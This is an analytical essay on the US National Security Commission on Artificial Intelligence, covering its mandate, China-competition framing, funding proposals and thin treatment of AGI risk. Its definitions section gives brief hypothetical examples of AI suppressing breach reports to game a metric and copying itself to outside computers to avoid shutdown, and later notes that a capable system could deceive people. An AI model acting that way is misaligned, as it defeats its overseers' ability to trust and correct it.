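# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Risks of General AI

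## What was the commission, and what did Congress ask it to do?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US federal body that advised Congress and the President on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security from March 2019 to October 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. Its main product, a 756-page final report published in March 2021, presented AI mainly as a competition with China that the United States has to win.

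Critics have since faulted the commission for silence about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. AGI risk is the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe because people lose control of it, somebody misuses it, or rivals race recklessly to build it. The seriousness of this criticism depends partly on what Congress asked the commission to do. If the law had confined the commissioners to the AI of 2018, or to weapons, it would be unfair to blame them for leaving AGI out.

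### How Congress set it up

Congress created the commission through Section 1051 of its defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which it named after Senator John S. McCain. Congress passes such an act each year to set policy and authorize spending for the US military. The American Institute of Physics identified Representative Elise Stefanik of New York, who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018 at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district.

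A Senate bill from the same year, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (Ernst and Cortez Masto, 2018), proposed a broader commission with the same name and the same definition of AI. It would have addressed "economic security" as well as defense, and its list of subjects included workers who lose their jobs to automation, the theft of intellectual property, privacy protections and the use of AI by the police. None of these is a separate item on the list that Congress enacted, which keeps much closer to defense.

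The commission had 15 members and could only make recommendations. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the law let the Pentagon pick two members and set a deadline of 13 November 2018 for appointments. The Secretary of Commerce picked one member, and the top Republican and top Democrat on each chamber's armed services, commerce and intelligence committees picked the other twelve. Section 1051 placed the commission "in the executive branch". In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) argued that the separation of powers ruled this out because members of Congress picked most of the commissioners. The administration would therefore treat the commission as an independent entity.

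The members were technology executives, researchers, university leaders and former officials. In the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission said it had worked in a bipartisan way and reached consensus, and Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records a unanimous vote to approve the text. Ernst and Cortez Masto would have guaranteed room for dissenting opinions in the appendices of every report. Because all 15 members accepted the text, readers can learn little from it about which of them wanted more on a given subject, or who objected.

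Other records fill part of that gap. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued the commission in September 2019 after failing to get the commission's documents. That December, a federal court ruled that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 it ruled that the commission had to hold open meetings. By the time of the final report, the commission had released more than 2,500 pages and held five public plenary sessions totaling about 15 hours. The report's preface describes these disclosures and meetings as a commitment to transparency and doesn't mention the lawsuit.

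### From first meeting to final report

C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*, a January 2019 article on the commission's new members, said that $10 million and 22 months were "probably not" enough to shape the future of AI. The commission ultimately had more than 22 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | Section 1051 becomes law |
| 11 March 2019 | First meeting, in Washington |
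| July 2019 | Initial report |
| November 2019 | First interim report |
| March 2020 | First quarterly memo |
| July 2020 | Second quarterly memo |
| October 2020 | Second interim report, which doubles as the third quarterly memo |
| January 2021 | Public draft of the final report |
| 1 March 2021 | Final report goes to Congress and the President |
| 1 October 2021 | The commission dissolves |

The original plan was more conventional, with an interim report due in May 2019, annual reports in August 2019 and August 2020, and the final report in October 2020. It appears in NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a bundle of early slides, biographies and talking points that EPIC obtained and published.

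The commissioners came up with the idea of quarterly memos and worked it out with the two armed services committees. In the letter that opens NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), they say they are determined to match the pace of change in AI. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that they could not withdraw for a year and then deliver a report, and that they had already made over 80 recommendations. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) followed a month later, with 66 recommendations on subjects including research funding, government hiring, microchips and alliances. Congress wrote several of the commission's proposals into the next defense act before the final report was finished.

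The commission built its program in public, in stages, during 2020. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) already has the eight chapters on defense in their final order. The overview page of the published version, NSCAI's *The Final Report*, lists 16 chapters in two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". The report also contains "Blueprints for Action", which give detailed steps for individual departments, and appendices that include draft legislation.

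### What counted as AI

Congress gave the commission a definition of AI in five parts. The term includes each of the following:

1. any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when it receives data;
2. an artificial system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks calling for abilities like a human's, such as perceiving, thinking, planning, learning, communicating or acting physically;
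3. an artificial system whose designers mean it to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind rather than for one skill) and neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
5. an artificial system whose designers mean it to act rationally, including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

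Congress used the same five parts in Section 238 of the same act, which deals with the Pentagon's own AI projects. The notes to the US Code's *Research and development projects* (2020) include the section's text.

Most AI in use in 2018 was narrow AI, which does one task or a small set of tasks. For example, a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage may do this better than a tired analyst, but it can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single system able to interpret the footage, draft the intelligence summary, debug the drone's software and plan the next month's supplies, each about as well as a specialist. No such system existed when Congress passed the law.

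The fourth part of the definition, which refers to a single "cognitive task", fits narrow AI well. But the third part covers systems that think or act like a human, and the fifth covers agents that pursue goals by reasoning, planning and acting. Both are close to what researchers mean by AGI, and "any artificial system" in the first part sets no upper limit on ability. It is hard to read the five parts in a way that includes the drone program but excludes AGI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) observed that the act defined AI "quite broadly".

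But the definition doesn't separate general from narrow AI either. The commission's early papers include a sheet that lists the statutory definition alongside those from the Pentagon, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), a Stanford-based study and others. None of them separates the two, and nothing on the sheet suggests that general systems might pose problems of their own.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Suppose an agency tells a system to reduce the number of reported security breaches, and the system learns to suppress the reports. The system is misaligned, because it lowers the number without making the agency more secure. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), a comment on defense legislation by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes misalignment as a threat to the trustworthiness of AI systems and to "human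 command".

Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to outside computers before its operators can switch it off.

An AI accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system that fails or behaves unexpectedly, as when targeting software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. Accidents differ from misuse, which Schmidt and colleagues emphasized in their 2020 testimony, where systems "work exactly how they are designed to work but for terrible purposes". Accidents also don't require AGI, since much simpler software could make the same targeting mistake. However much the commission wrote about accidents, it was therefore not necessarily addressing AGI risk.

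### The ten subjects

Section 1051 told the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defense needs. Under that heading Congress listed ten subjects, which the commission's early slides give as follows, in shortened form here:

- (A) the competitiveness of the United States in AI;
- (B) ways to keep a technological advantage;
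- (C) trends in international cooperation and competitiveness, including foreign investment;
- (D) ways to encourage investment in basic and advanced research;
- (E) incentives to attract and recruit talent;
- (F) risks from US and foreign advances in the military use of AI, including the laws of war and escalation dynamics, meaning the ways a conflict can grow;
- (G) ethical considerations in future security and defense uses;
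- (H) data standards and the sharing of training data;
- (I) the evolution of AI and appropriate mechanisms for managing it, as these relate to national security and defense;
- (J) other matters of the commission's choosing.

The first item on Congress's list is competitiveness, and the next four are mostly about how to maintain it. The commission was therefore doing as Congress had asked when it spent most of its pages on research money, talent and rivals. Risk first appears in item (F), which covers only dangers from military use. That includes an accident with an autonomous weapon, but not a civilian laboratory losing control of a powerful system.

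AGI fits better under item (I), which covers the evolution of AI and so includes what it may become. The item's phrase "mechanisms for managing such technology" is about as close as the statute comes to mentioning control. The preface to the final report lists the subjects of Section 1051 but shortens item (I) to "the future evolution of AI", omitting the part about managing the technology. Perhaps this was only to save space, but the omitted part is the one most relevant to AGI risk.

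The preface omits item (J), at Section 1051(b)(2)(J), which covers "any other matters the Commission deems relevant to the common defense of the Nation". By writing "deems", Congress left the judgment to the commissioners. A technology that might escape human control, or that two governments might rush to finish first, could plainly be relevant to the common defense if they thought it likely enough to deserve the space. The legal case for excluding the subject is weak, because the items before (J) already include military risk and the evolution of the technology. A lawyer might reply that a catch-all should be read in light of the items before it, and that the whole list sits under an instruction to advance AI, but that is a fair point only about emphasis.

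The commission's own practice is also evidence against a strict reading. It published a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic, which no item on the list mentions. It also gave a full chapter of the final report to intellectual property, one of the subjects in the Senate bill that have no item of their own in Section 1051. Like these two subjects, AGI could be made to fit under competitiveness or the common defense.

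The law did not push the commission to focus on item (I). The early slides show that the commission's planners first turned their mandate into a proposal for five working groups. Two were about "maintaining global leadership", one about international competitiveness, one about benefits to citizens and the economy, and one about preparing citizens for AI, with "how to accelerate acceptance and excitement" among its topics. Explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people, appears under research, and treaties and arms control appear under competitiveness. No group was devoted to safety, accidents or the long-run course of AI. These were proposals from the first months, and the commission was free to revise them, but the planners do not seem to have thought that item (I) needed its own group.

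Congress did not name AGI in 2018, but it has since become more willing to use the term. DefenseScoop reported that a later defense bill proposed a Pentagon panel to make policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, records that Congress enacted a law in December 2025 providing for a steering committee to assess where AI is heading and what risks it brings. The commissioners of 2019 were allowed to take up that question, but their instructions were vague enough that they could fulfill them without doing so.

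## How did the commission argue that AI is a contest with China?

The commissioners argued that AI strengthens nearly everything a country does, that China had set out to lead in it, and that the United States would lose its place in the world if China succeeded. They did not think the contest had a single endpoint, and wrote in the executive summary of their final report that it is "not like the space race to the moon". They also did not claim that China was ahead overall. Their argument links claims about economies, armies and internet platforms, some of which are much better supported than others.

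### The chain of reasoning

The January draft explained AI's importance by quoting Thomas Edison, who in 1901 called electricity "the field of fields". The commissioners expected AI, like electricity, to become part of almost every other technology. A machine that perceives, decides and acts faster than a person gives its owner an advantage in medicine, farming, logistics and war. The economic gains then pay for research, armed forces and influence abroad. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) had already argued briefly that the nation with the strongest economic base leads the world, that this base depends on innovation, and that innovation will depend on AI. The commissioners thought that in war, better data, computing power and algorithms would come to matter more than the size of an army.

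The commission also thought that only the United States and China had the money, companies, talent and research base to lead in AI, although many other governments had AI strategies.

In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with dated goals and funding to meet them. According to NSCAI's draft, the Chinese state backs "national champion" firms, including Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. These firms develop AI at home, serve state priorities that feed military and security programs, and capture markets abroad. China also pays for digital infrastructure on several continents, and its laws make it nearly impossible for a company to keep data from the authorities. The commissioners accused China of extracting foreign knowledge through espionage, recruitment and investment. American firms, by contrast, compete for market share and have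 no particular duty to the state. The commissioners admired that arrangement but expected it to lose to China's, since even the largest technology companies could not match the resources of a state.

In NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, which opens the half of the final report on technology competition, the commissioners wrote that China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States within about ten years. They conceded that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but said the gap was closing quickly. Their evidence was weaker than their tone suggested. In the draft, the footnote for the claim that China was already a peer in some areas cites a 2020 paper by Schmidt, the commission's own chairman, and the political scientist Graham Allison. The footnote for the ten-year forecast cites an index by a news company, Tortoise Media.

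The interim report also noted that China's total research and development spending rose thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015, and that forecasters expected it to pass American spending within a decade. It cited a study projecting that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10% of AI papers the year after the report, and in the top 1% by 2025. These trends are real, but the figures measure budgets and papers rather than working systems, and the spending figures cover all of science.

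The commissioners then argued that an early lead could reinforce itself. A shopping app with more customers records more purchases, so its recommendations improve, which brings in more customers and more data. Eventually a few companies become entrenched as dominant platforms. In the draft, the commissioners warned that if those companies were Chinese, the result would be not just a loss for American business but "the digital foundation for a geopolitical challenge to the United States".

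A little over a year earlier, the commissioners had been less sure that data worked this way. In the interim report, NSCAI wrote that China's advantage in data "may be overstated". Extra data would bring diminishing returns as algorithms improved, and synthetic data (examples that a computer generates) could replace some of it. Data also helps only with the task it describes. Records of what Chinese consumers buy are the best data for predicting their future purchases, but may be of little use for anything else. The commissioners did not repeat these doubts when they described the loop in the draft's introduction.

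The last step in the commission's argument is political. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the final report, Schmidt and Work call the contest "a values competition" and describe China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a chilling precedent. The commissioners thought that whoever runs a country's networks, social media and online shops can collect its people's data, spread propaganda and apply pressure, so Chinese platforms would bring parts of China's system of control to other countries. They did not think the technology itself had an ideology.

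Yet the commission's own figures suggest that AI surveillance can spread even if China does not win. The interim report counted at least 74 countries besides China that used AI for surveillance, many of them liberal democracies. The commissioners replied that the important difference between governments is the rules they follow when using such tools. That is reasonable, but it implies that the outcome depends at least as much on domestic law as on who leads in AI.

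### From seven principles to two parts

The commission did not start with China as the organizing idea. In November 2019 NSCAI set out seven principles on which its members agreed:

1. Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
2. The government urgently needs to adopt AI for defense and security.
3. Companies and officials share responsibility for the safety and welfare of Americans.
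4. People are still essential, so the country should train talent at home and keep attracting it from abroad.
5. Measures that protect American AI must leave free inquiry intact.
6. Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
7. American AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

None of the seven mentions China, even in the longer version, which gives each a paragraph. The commissioners referred to "strategic competitors", "other states" and "authoritarian governments". According to FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*, Schmidt said at the launch that the report did not answer how far behind China was. Work added that the commission had tried not to keep a scorecard and wanted America to win "regardless of who the competitor is".

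The commissioners called China "our most serious strategic competitor" and gave a separate section to the "China entanglement challenge". American universities had trained many of China's best AI researchers, American laboratories relied on Chinese nationals, and investors in each country owned stakes in the other's companies. The commissioners wanted to stop espionage without losing the benefits of these ties, but said they had not yet worked out how. Fortune (2019) reported that they also wanted the two countries to set standards together for the responsible use of AI.

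NSCAI's language hardened in 2020, when it described its purpose in its first quarterly memo as speeding up American efforts "to win the AI competition". In another statement, it called China "a pacing competitor" (the rival against which the United States should measure itself) in a military, economic and ideological contest.

In its March 2021 report, NSCAI replaced the seven principles with two convictions. The executive summary said that AI was "world altering", and that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since World War II and China was the country able to end it. The report's two parts roughly match the first two principles in reverse order, with Part I on adopting AI for defense and Part II on global leadership. The other principles became chapters on talent, ethics, civil liberties and the protection of research. The interim report's fifth line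 of effort, "Marshal Global AI Cooperation", became a chapter on building a favorable international order with allies.

A small change of wording shows the same drift. At the end of the draft's introduction, the commissioners wrote that "a competitor" was determined to surpass the United States, and that whoever turned AI into applications first would have the advantage. The matching passage of the executive summary names China as the competitor and gives a different reason for the advantage, which is that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". A lead that builds on itself is much harder to catch than a lead in putting existing tools to use, where a country can rejoin the contest after a slow start.

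The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) continued the commission's work from October 2021. Former commission staff there recall starting out convinced that the distribution of power was changing, both because AI had arrived and because technology had become the main battleground between the United States and China. They may be right, but the commissioners did not make these ideas the frame for everything else until the final report.

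### The price of winning

The commission recommended large sums of federal spending alongside its argument. NSCAI's *Appendix E*, a table of funding recommendations, proposes doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year and creating a National Technology Foundation, a new agency to support emerging technologies.

| Fiscal year | AI research outside defense | National Technology Foundation |
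|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $15 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $20 billion |

The two columns overlap because the foundation would hand out some of the AI money, but neither contains the other. In 2023, for instance, the foundation's budget would exceed the entire civilian budget for AI research.

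In its 2020 budget, the government requested $973 million for AI research outside defense. The commission wanted $32 billion, about 33 times as much, within six years. Congress provided far less. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the figure for 2025 at about $3.3 billion. The American Institute of Physics reported that the commission also wanted $8 billion a year for defense AI research by 2025. Together, the $32 billion and the $8 billion match the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work call "a modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow, and compared the effort to the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

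The commission said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, the only area where it specified how large a lead it wanted. A generation is one step in manufacturing that fits smaller and more numerous components onto a chip. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's cutting-edge chips. They did not name Taiwan, but the description fits only Taiwan. They estimated that reviving American production would cost "perhaps $35 billion".

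The table in the appendix shows where that figure comes from. Its items add up to $34 billion. Factories would get $15 billion in grants, at about $3 billion per project, and $12 billion in research money would go to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. Another $5 billion would go to advanced packaging, the work of assembling finished chips into usable parts, and $2 billion to a national semiconductor center.

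Other large items include $8.2 billion for a new National Defense Education Act and $1 billion a year for intelligence technology. The dedicated budgets for safety and civil liberties are much smaller. The chapter on justified confidence, the commission's term for trust based on testing and accountability, has one budget item, $21.5 million for officials to oversee responsible use of AI. The chapter on civil liberties has $1.2 million for independent testing centers. These figures understate what the commission wanted to spend on safety, because some of the general research money would also have gone to making AI more reliable.

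### How much of the report is about China?

The commission mentions China by name less often than someone who had read only the criticism might expect. In the executive summary, the commissioners name China seven times and Russia twice. Of the summary's 15 passages on particular areas of policy, only the three on autonomous weapons, intellectual property and chips mention China. On the overview page, NSCAI describes each of the 16 chapters in a sentence or two and names China only for chapters 9 and 12. None of the 63 lines in the funding table mentions China.

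Counting mentions of China by name misses many references to it, because the commissioners often used other words. On the overview page, they wrote that the United States must stay two generations ahead of "potential adversaries" in chips, but in the executive summary they stated the same goal in terms of China. Schmidt and Work name China only four times in their letter, in two neighboring paragraphs, but they use the word "competition" 13 times. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that the report discussed China more than any other foreign nation.

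Some of the commission's recommendations would make sense even if China had no AI program. The government would still need people who can buy and run software (chapter 6), systems that work as designed (chapter 7) and limits on surveillance (chapter 8). Intelligence agencies would still want help sifting their data. But the case for rebuilding chip factories at public expense would be much weaker, and there would be little reason to create a White House council on technological competition.

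The charge that the report is almost wholly about China is wrong as a description of its subjects, but close to right as an explanation of why the commissioners thought the matter urgent and worth so much money. Friendly readers also saw the report as mainly about competing with China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed it in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

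### Research ties, civil liberties and talks

The commissioners recommended "targeted disentanglement" from China in key sectors, while most research and trade continued. They called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, more disclosure from investors and stricter vetting of some visas. In chapter 9, NSCAI wrote that relations between American and Chinese researchers and markets are deep and "often mutually beneficial", and that dramatic steps to end them could be costly for Americans. Klein, reporting on the final report for the South China Morning Post, wrote that the commission urged head-on competition but not a complete break.

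The commission also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology, separate from the crisis stability talks it suggested elsewhere. The two governments would use it to look for joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and to raise concerns about particular uses of technology. Schmidt and Work added that countries should "race together" toward goals like new vaccines, though they meant partners rather than rivals.

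These passages seem sincere, and they rule out the crudest reading of the report. But the proposed agenda is narrow. Its examples of cooperation are problems that AI might help solve. The dangers of AI itself would come up, if at all, among the "concerns around specific uses", a phrase that fits facial recognition better than it fits a system that people can no longer control.

In the chapter on civil liberties, the commissioners asked for more openness about government AI, stronger oversight, and a way for people to challenge decisions that affect them. Americans would need these protections whatever China did, but the commissioners also wanted to show the world "a democratic model" as an alternative to China's. The protections became another way to compete with China, which may have made it easier for 15 people with quite different backgrounds to agree on them.

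### What The Nation objected to

One of the sharpest attacks came from the left. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* (2021) compared the report to the Cold War scares over a Soviet lead in bombers and missiles. It predicted that if Congress adopted the whole program, universities would become "outposts of the Department of Defense" and the military would take money away from work on medicine and the climate.

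The commission's budget answers most of this criticism well. By 2026, the commission wanted four dollars spent on civilian AI research for every dollar spent on defense AI research, with the civilian money spent through agencies including the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The comparison with the missile gap is also a little unfair, because politicians in the 1950s claimed that the Soviets were ahead, while the commissioners admitted that the indexes favored the United States.

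The Nation also accused the commissioners of wanting America "to become more like China" by using private companies for military ends. The commissioners had already denied this in chapter 9, where they said they were not calling for a state-directed economy, a five-year plan or "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian technology available to its army. Their proposals did differ from China's approach, since the digital academy and reserve corps would recruit volunteers and no company would have to take a Pentagon contract. But they also said that the American system was too scattered to win and needed a stronger government role, an idea they got partly from watching China.

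The objection about Chinese scholars is harder to answer. The Nation acknowledged that the commission opposed cutting all scientific links, but doubted that anyone could carry out the extra visa checks and financial monitoring without systematic discrimination. The commissioners had said in 2019 that any restrictions should be narrow and tied to specific threats, and in 2021 they asked for "nuanced risk assessments". They also had a strong reason to be careful because about 80% of foreign computer science PhDs trained in the United States, including Chinese graduates, stayed after their degrees. These points explain why discrimination would be foolish, but they would not stop an overcautious university or consulate from discriminating.

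The Nation warned of an arms race "with little end in sight" and questioned whether AI would decide future battles. The commissioners' best reply is that nobody can fend off a drone swarm or a machine-speed cyberattack without AI, so a country that declines to adopt it leaves its soldiers exposed without making anyone else stop. This is a persuasive argument for defenses, but a Chinese commission could have made the same argument about the United States. Apart from a two-generation lead in chips, the American commissioners never said how large a lead would be enough, so their reasoning gives neither side a point at which to stop.

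The Nation raised concerns about biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, lost research ties and wasted money, but did not complain that the commission had neglected general AI. A reader in March 2021 could reject the idea of an AI race with China without thinking about loss of control over AI.

### Was China racing?

The commissioners were describing a real race, if "race" means a contest to build up AI as a source of wealth and military strength. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a survey of Chinese policy up to May 2026, finds that the two countries have "comparable ambitions for scale and international reach". But while the commissioners described a centrally directed Chinese plan, the survey describes a government that coordinates many actors across an industry less concentrated than the American one.

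*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that an American push to get there first could provoke the race that the push assumes is already under way. The paper names three dangers: a rival could overtake the United States, the rivalry could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of what they build. As an example of American attitudes, it quotes a different advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Schmidt's commission had used the same comparison in 2019 to make the opposite point, writing that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project".

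The commission's argument was older and more modest than the one that Rendall and colleagues attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others at little cost. On that view, a lead of a few months might be decisive. The commissioners expected power to build up over years through productivity, platforms and better weapons, with many contests along the way. Evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence therefore greatly weakens the dominance doctrine's picture of a rival about to win everything, but only slightly weakens the commission's argument. The commission comes closest to the dominance doctrine in its executive summary, where it mentions first-mover advantages.

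The commission's forecast partly fits what Chinese companies have done since 2021. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, credit Chinese laboratories with real innovations and report that Chinese firms put adoption first, at home and abroad. The commissioners, too, had said that getting AI into use was the hard part. The self-reinforcing loop of users and data looks weaker, because many of these firms release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A hospital in Brazil that runs a Chinese model on its own computers sends no patient data back to China. Such releases may still win China influence, though not by the route the commissioners feared.

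Chips have mattered about as much as the commission expected. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes rapid Chinese progress across the whole industry but lists limited access to advanced chips among its weaknesses. The United States partly caused that shortage, which makes it harder to say who was racing whom. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) treats the race as real and dates its new era to the first American controls on chip exports under President Biden, in October 2022, and the release of ChatGPT a month later. By that dating, the commission declared a race a year and a half before it properly began, and one of the two events that started it was a policy of the kind the commission had recommended.

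## What did the final report say about general AI?

The commission discussed general AI in one short passage, headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It is in a background chapter, "Artificial Intelligence in Context", which comes before the 16 numbered chapters and explains the technology to readers who don't work with it. The passage is the last of the chapter's five entries on where AI research was heading, after those on human-machine teamwork, new ways of learning, chips for small devices, and reasoning.

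The final report, published in March 2021, briefly acknowledges that AGI might be dangerous and calls for research on the danger. In the January draft, the commissioners gave AGI eight sentences, about 200 words, presenting it as a distant goal worth pursuing without mentioning that it might be dangerous.

### The argument in the January draft

NSCAI started from the limits of existing AI, which had "narrow and deep competencies". The commissioners wrote that people differ from it in three ways: they learn without anyone marking each example right or wrong, they carry skills from one task to another, and they reason with a large store of common sense. For example, a child who has learned to pour milk can pour sand without being taught and knows not to pour it on the carpet, while a program trained to recognize jugs in photographs has learned nothing about pouring.

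The commissioners then introduced AGI as a term that "some researchers" use for the goal of taking AI beyond "narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". This describes a direction of progress, whereas RAND Europe (2025) sets a threshold, defining AGI as AI systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work". A government can ask when somebody will cross a threshold and what should be ready by then, but general progress in a direction gives it no particular moment for a decision. The commissioners seem to have preferred to describe a direction, since they wrote "more general AI" five times in the chapter and "AGI" once.

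According to the final report, some researchers expected specific breakthroughs to produce general, human-like abilities, while others expected the field to keep extending AI along one or more "dimensions of skills". The commissioners took no side, but the question matters a great deal for risk. If generality depends on one missing idea, whoever finds it might have a far more capable system within months, and officials would get little warning. If it comes skill by skill, people will have many intermediate systems to test and can learn from mistakes while they are still small.

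The commissioners concluded only that general AI would need significant progress in all the research areas the chapter had just described, without drawing either implication. Those areas include edge computing, which means running AI on phones and other small devices, but it's hard to see why a general system would have to fit on a phone. The commissioners were probably thinking of learning and reasoning.

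In its entry on reasoning, the commission wrote that a system with common sense could model the "purpose, intentions, and behavior" of people and work out the likely consequences of an action. It expected this research to make AI easier to explain and to help find and reduce bias, which would make more general AI more trustworthy. That is plausible for some failures. Software that knows what a school bus is for, for example, is less likely to mistake one for a troop carrier. But while common sense removes mistakes that come from ignorance, it doesn't determine what a system will try to do with its knowledge. A system with a good model of people's intentions is also better able to deceive them or to predict when they will switch it off.

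The entry on human-machine teams comes closer to the subject of control. It lists "delegated authority, observability, predictability, directability, and trust" as open research issues. Directability means roughly that people can steer a system while it works. But the commissioners had cooperation in mind, and their footnote cites studies of software that works alongside people, including one by commissioner Eric Horvitz. They did not ask whether people could still steer the machine if it became the more capable member of the team.

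The draft has one sentence on who was trying to build general AI, and it mentions only "some efforts". The main text names no company or country and gives no budget. The footnote cites two popular web articles, "Top 4 AI companies leading in the race towards Artificial General Intelligence" from the blogging site Towards Data Science and "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI" from Analytics India Magazine. This sourcing is thin compared with other parts of the chapter, where the commissioners cited *Nature* on superconductors and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. In the passage on general AI, they cited no research on the safety of general systems.

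The commissioners wrote that achieving AGI would have an "enormous" impact on the economy, society and security. They gave no example of the effect on security, and "impact" could mean anything from a perfect missile defense to a system that nobody can shut down. The passage also doesn't mention China, which is odd because the commissioners' case for urgency elsewhere rests on who leads in AI, and a lead in general AI ought to matter more than a lead in image recognition. They did not call for a race to AGI, but they also did not consider that one might start anyway, even though the first article they cited had the word "race" in its title.

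In the final sentence, the commissioners predicted that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but wrote that the United States "should not shy away from studying, analyzing, and working to achieve" systems with more human-like capabilities. The wording implies that the reason to shy away would be a slow and uncertain payoff. "Studying" and "analyzing" could include safety research aimed at preventing loss of control, but "working to achieve" makes it much clearer that the commissioners wanted the country to try to build general AI.

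They did not explain how. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* provides detailed action plans for every numbered chapter except chapter 4, on autonomous weapons. The background chapter has no plan, so nothing attached to this passage assigns any department to pursue AGI or study its risks.

### What changed by March

The published chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, keeps the passage's heading and first sentence word for word. Most edits to the surrounding prose are cosmetic. For example, "ten years" became "10 years", and the commissioners cited a paper whose first author was commissioner Andrew Moore, on the "AI stack" (the layers of talent, data, hardware and software that a working system needs).

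The web edition shows only a heading and one sentence for each of the five research entries, with the rest behind a link marked "More Details". Readers who don't click will learn that AI is still narrow and quite unlike human intelligence, but they won't see the commission's view on whether to change that.

On page 36, the published report also makes two points of substance that are not in the January version of the passage. It acknowledges that AGI could be dangerous and calls for research on value alignment, meaning alignment with human values. The commissioners seem to have added both points in the last weeks before publication.

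With this addition, the final report does mention AGI risk, but only in a very small part of a very long document, and it covers only part of the problem. Alignment research addresses the danger that a system will pursue the wrong goals. It does little to stop a government from using an obedient system for terrible purposes, or to stop two companies from skipping safety checks because each fears finishing second. An official who accepted the recommendation would know to fund some laboratories, but not whether to monitor the companies trying to build AGI.

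The commissioners were revising their treatment of AGI so late that readers can't assume the final report kept the draft's forecast. Writers can safely quote "decades away" as the commission's view in January 2021, but they should include the date.

In both versions, NSCAI wrote that the fundamental question about AI is "no longer how this technology works" but what it can do for the user. The words come from a 2019 magazine article by Moore. They are reasonable advice for a manager deciding whether to buy a translation tool, but they fit awkwardly with the call for alignment research. How the technology works still matters for alignment, since engineers who can't interpret a model have trouble checking what goals it has learned. In a footnote to the same paragraph, NSCAI warned that modern machine-learning models are often so complex that they are "opaque and difficult to interpret".

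### GPT-3 and the trouble with forecasts

Two pages before the passage on general AI, NSCAI warned that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult". The commissioners wrote that five years earlier, few people would have predicted systems that could produce text almost indistinguishable from human prose. The warning appears unchanged in the published chapter. Its footnote cites the paper that introduced GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

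The unqualified "decades away" is strange so soon afterward. The commissioners gave no source, range or probability for the estimate. They were much more careful about China, saying it "could" overtake the United States within ten years and citing support in a footnote.

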